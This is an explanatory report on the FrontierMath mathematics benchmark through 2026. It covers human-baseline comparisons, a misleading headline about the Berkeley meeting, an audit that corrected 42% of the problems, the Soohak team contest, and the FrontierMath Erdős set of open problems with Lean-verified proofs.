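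Two later standards include items that Epoch left out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They think much of it applies to other fields. For a human baseline, it requires a description of the participants and how they were recruited, their scores, the differences from the AI's test, and how the testers got them to perform well. Epoch covered nearly all of this. It recruited through an open sign-up and reserved the right to choose among the applicants. However, its article mentioned that the teams had internet access but not that the model had none. The checklist also includes a measure of uncertainty, and Epoch gave no interval for any score. Another item is predictions about future performance, and Epoch did predict that AI would pass the human range by the end of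 2025.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want people and models to have the same instructions, answer format and tools, a rule broken here by unequal access to web search. They also want a large sample of ordinary adults with at least a secondary education. That would be pointless for FrontierMath, because nearly all of them would score zero. Their proposal to report the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms would suit FrontierMath better. They avoid using the best human score as the main threshold because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, which is also a problem for the any-team score. But with only eight teams, each would count for 12.5 percentage points, so Epoch would have needed many more to report a useful percentile.

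Declerck and colleagues also found wrong and ambiguous answers in the tests they examined, and FrontierMath had more errors than anyone knew in 2025. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another five, together over two-fifths of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If the competition problems were typical, about ten of the 23 later needed correction or removal, and some of the fifteen that nobody solved may have been impossible to get right.

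## Headlines, rising scores and a corrected benchmark, May 2025 to December 2026

Seven weeks after the competition at MIT, Epoch brought thirty well-known mathematicians to Berkeley for the weekend of 17 and 18 May 2025. They came to write problems for Tier 4, which Epoch was finishing, and Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini failed to solve. The mathematicians split into groups of six and looked for problems that they could solve but the model could not. By the end of the weekend they had found ten such problems.

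### What the Berkeley meeting could show

Scientific American first published the article under the accurate headline *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Live Science then republished it as *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, which is misleading. The mathematicians found problems that beat the model, and nobody measured how many problems they could solve themselves. Someone who builds a problem around a known solution does not have to find that solution. The article also omits how many problems o4-mini got right, so the model's success rate is unknown too.

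Specialists at the meeting did have trouble writing problems that o4-mini would fail. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and one of the judges, tried a number theory problem that he said experts would recognise as an open question. Participants were looking for problems they could solve, so "open" presumably meant that nobody had published a solution. The model spent two minutes on the literature, worked through a simpler version, and gave a correct answer after about ten minutes. Ono told Scientific American that in some ways such models were "already outperforming most of our best graduate students in the world."

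The only measurement from that spring doesn't support so strong a claim. At MIT, o4-mini had roughly matched the average team, and the best teams had beaten it. Ono was probably right if he meant speed or breadth of knowledge, but he didn't specify. The article mentions that he also worked for Epoch as a freelance mathematical consultant, so he was not an independent observer. Yang Hui He, another mathematician in the article, compared the model to a very good graduate student, but worried that people would trust it too much because it "says everything with so much confidence."

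The payment rule also affected later scores. Epoch paid for problems that o4-mini failed, so o4-mini was bound to do badly on Tier 4. Other models probably scored lower too, because models tend to solve the same problems. Of the 165 problems in Tiers 1–3 that any model had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 13%. That low score is partly a result of how the authors chose their problems.

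### The forecast for the end of 2025

When Epoch AI published the human baseline, it thought AI systems would likely be unambiguously above 30–50% by the end of the year. These are single-attempt scores on v1, the version of FrontierMath in use at the time:

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 (v1) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o4-mini (medium) | 19% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (medium) | 29% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% |
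| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% |

The forecast was slightly wrong, judging by these scores. Gemini 3 Pro was near the middle of the range. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was a new record when Epoch AI reported it, so no model had scored above the range in 2025.

Epoch AI marked Gemini 3 Pro wrong on ten of the 290 problems because of technical failures. If it had solved all ten, it would have scored about 41%, still inside the range. GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch's usual token limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens, so part of the rise in model scores came from looser limits, while the human figure still came from a single afternoon.

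The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5 solved 43% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. The closest human comparison is Epoch's estimate of 52% for eight teams combined, which includes an adjustment that Epoch itself doubted. By that measure, GPT-5 was still behind in October. Pooling 127 runs of many different models raised the total to 57%, but that gave the models far more attempts than the teams.

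GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of it. This fits Epoch's earlier explanation of how models solve problems with little creativity.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 7% when it released the benchmark. It says second reviews of a random sample later found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

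An error can make a correct solution count as wrong. One public problem contained a misprint, and several models gave the right answer to the problem as printed. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 gave to a Tier 4 problem. It regraded those answers. Another Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch had to rerun the models on it.

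Epoch then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026 it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before it released new scores. It released the corrected version, v2, on 12 June. Epoch had corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

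Human reviewers had missed most of these errors, perhaps because checking an answer properly can take as long as solving the problem. A model can attempt every problem many times, and if its answer repeatedly differs from the official one, there is good reason to recheck the problem. This method is less likely to catch a mistake that both the problem's author and the models made.

Epoch's October study found that further attempts at the benchmark yielded fewer and fewer new solutions. Epoch assumed that at most 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. But after the audit, v2 changed or removed 43% of Tiers 1–3. The remaining 57% equals the share of problems that models had solved at least once, though the exact match is probably a coincidence, since models could have matched the official answer on some of the faulty problems.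 Still, faulty problems probably explain much of the models' apparent limit.

Epoch scored GPT-5.4 Pro on both versions, so its two scores show the size of the effect. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark results, lists the v2 scores.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 50% (about 145 of 290) | 82.5% (235 of 285) |
| Tier 4 | 38% (18 of 48) | 58.5% (24 of 41) |

The same model gained more than 32 points on Tiers 1–3. Comparing its v1 score with another model's v2 score would therefore suggest rapid progress even if there had been none. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores had risen across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the best model no longer scored lower on the hardest tier than on the other three.

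Epoch's forecast may therefore have been more accurate than it seemed, because a model that scored 38% on v1 could have scored well above 50% on a corrected test. But the human range was also based on v1 problems, so correcting them would have changed it as well.

### What the correction does to the human baseline

Fable 5's 87% and the human 30–50% come from different tests, so comparing them does not settle whether the model outperforms people. Perhaps ten of the 23 competition problems were faulty, and the human teams may have lost points on them, as the models did.

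If all ten faulty problems were among the fifteen that nobody solved, the average team would have scored 34% on the remaining thirteen, o4-mini 38%, and the eight teams together 62%. The model would still lead the average team by about 0.6 of a problem, because both faced the same faulty questions. The audit therefore barely affects the comparison between o4-mini and the teams, but it makes the human score itself very uncertain.

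Epoch AI doesn't appear to have rescored the competition. Its v2 changelog gives the number of corrected and removed problems but doesn't mention the 23 problems that the teams attempted. Epoch could regrade the teams' answers, if it kept them, on problems where only the official answer was wrong. But the teams would have to retry any problem whose statement was wrong, as the models did in January.

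Even so, 87% is far above the 62% in this example, which combines the efforts of forty people. The best models of mid-2026 would almost certainly have beaten any of the MIT teams under the same rules. This is an inference, because no one has tested a group of mathematicians on v2.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI had access to many of the Tier 4 solutions, but that can't explain much of this result. Epoch had held out 20 of the original private problems, and at least 13 of those remained after it removed seven problems. GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of the remaining held-out problems. Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models, because only one problem is left to solve.

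### Five teams and another benchmark

Son and colleagues' human baseline for Soohak is the closest thing to a repeat of Epoch's competition. Its five teams of five also had four and a half hours and could use the internet but not AI. They were given 79 problems instead of 23, which left about 17 minutes of one person's time per problem, roughly a third of what the MIT teams had.

This time a model, Gemini 3 Pro, beat all the teams combined. It solved 48 problems with one attempt at each, while the teams solved 40 between them. No other model passed the combined human score, though several beat the best individual team. The selection of problems didn't obviously favour the models, because most submissions could enter the benchmark only if at least some smaller open-weight models failed to solve them.

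Son and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The teams had a time limit and the models had a token budget, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Conditions also varied between sessions, and people seemed more engaged when they shared a room. They tended to avoid long problems full of notation, even ones that were not especially difficult, while the models put similar effort into every problem.

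The team of researchers with PhDs scored lower than the best undergraduate teams, whose members had olympiad experience. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, since a short test across many fields rewards quick solutions more than deep knowledge of one area. The MIT competition had a similar format, though Epoch matched its advanced problems to the participants' fields. A model that wins such a contest has beaten people at fast problem-solving, which is only a small part of a mathematician's work.

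### Problems nobody has solved

By May 2026 Epoch AI was arguing for a different kind of test. Epoch's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. Models had become too good at such tasks, so a new benchmark would have to drop at least one of these features. One option was to set problems that no human could solve, so that the benchmark would still be useful after models matched the experts.

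Epoch had already started a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer could check, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them. But most open questions in mathematics call for a proof, and a program can't check an ordinary written proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, therefore requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose problems he considered especially interesting and difficult, which became 68 conjectures to prove or disprove.

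Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

One of the three was a question from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two work, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that N can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ, provided n is large enough. The cheapest successful run cost $405, so the result didn't count towards the 3%.

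The score may understate what the model can do, because the model has to formalise a proof as well as find one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI result whose 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise. The same announcement called AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon." But by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

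These scores can't provide a new human baseline. People had solved none of the 68 problems when Bloom chose them, so the human score was necessarily zero. The First Proof project has the opposite bias, because its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, which makes the human score 100%. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, expert referees in its second round reviewed the work of four AI systems and, for seven of the ten problems, passed at least one solution.

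Results announced outside a benchmark are even harder to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." It is often unclear how much a result cost or how much a mathematician guided the model. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed, and said it had been discovered using Claude Fable 5. The counterexample settles the question in three dimensions, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because nobody has disclosed all the problems people have tried to solve with AI.

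Adamczewski and Bloom also acknowledge that their benchmark tests whether a model can answer questions but not whether it can find good ones. They cite Daniel Litt, who says that in his research, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

Mathematicians still have work to do after a computer has accepted a proof. Lean had already confirmed that GPT-6 Astra's argument for the 1931 problem, a construction with matrices, was correct. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski regard their explanations of the five solutions as placeholders until human experts write full accounts.
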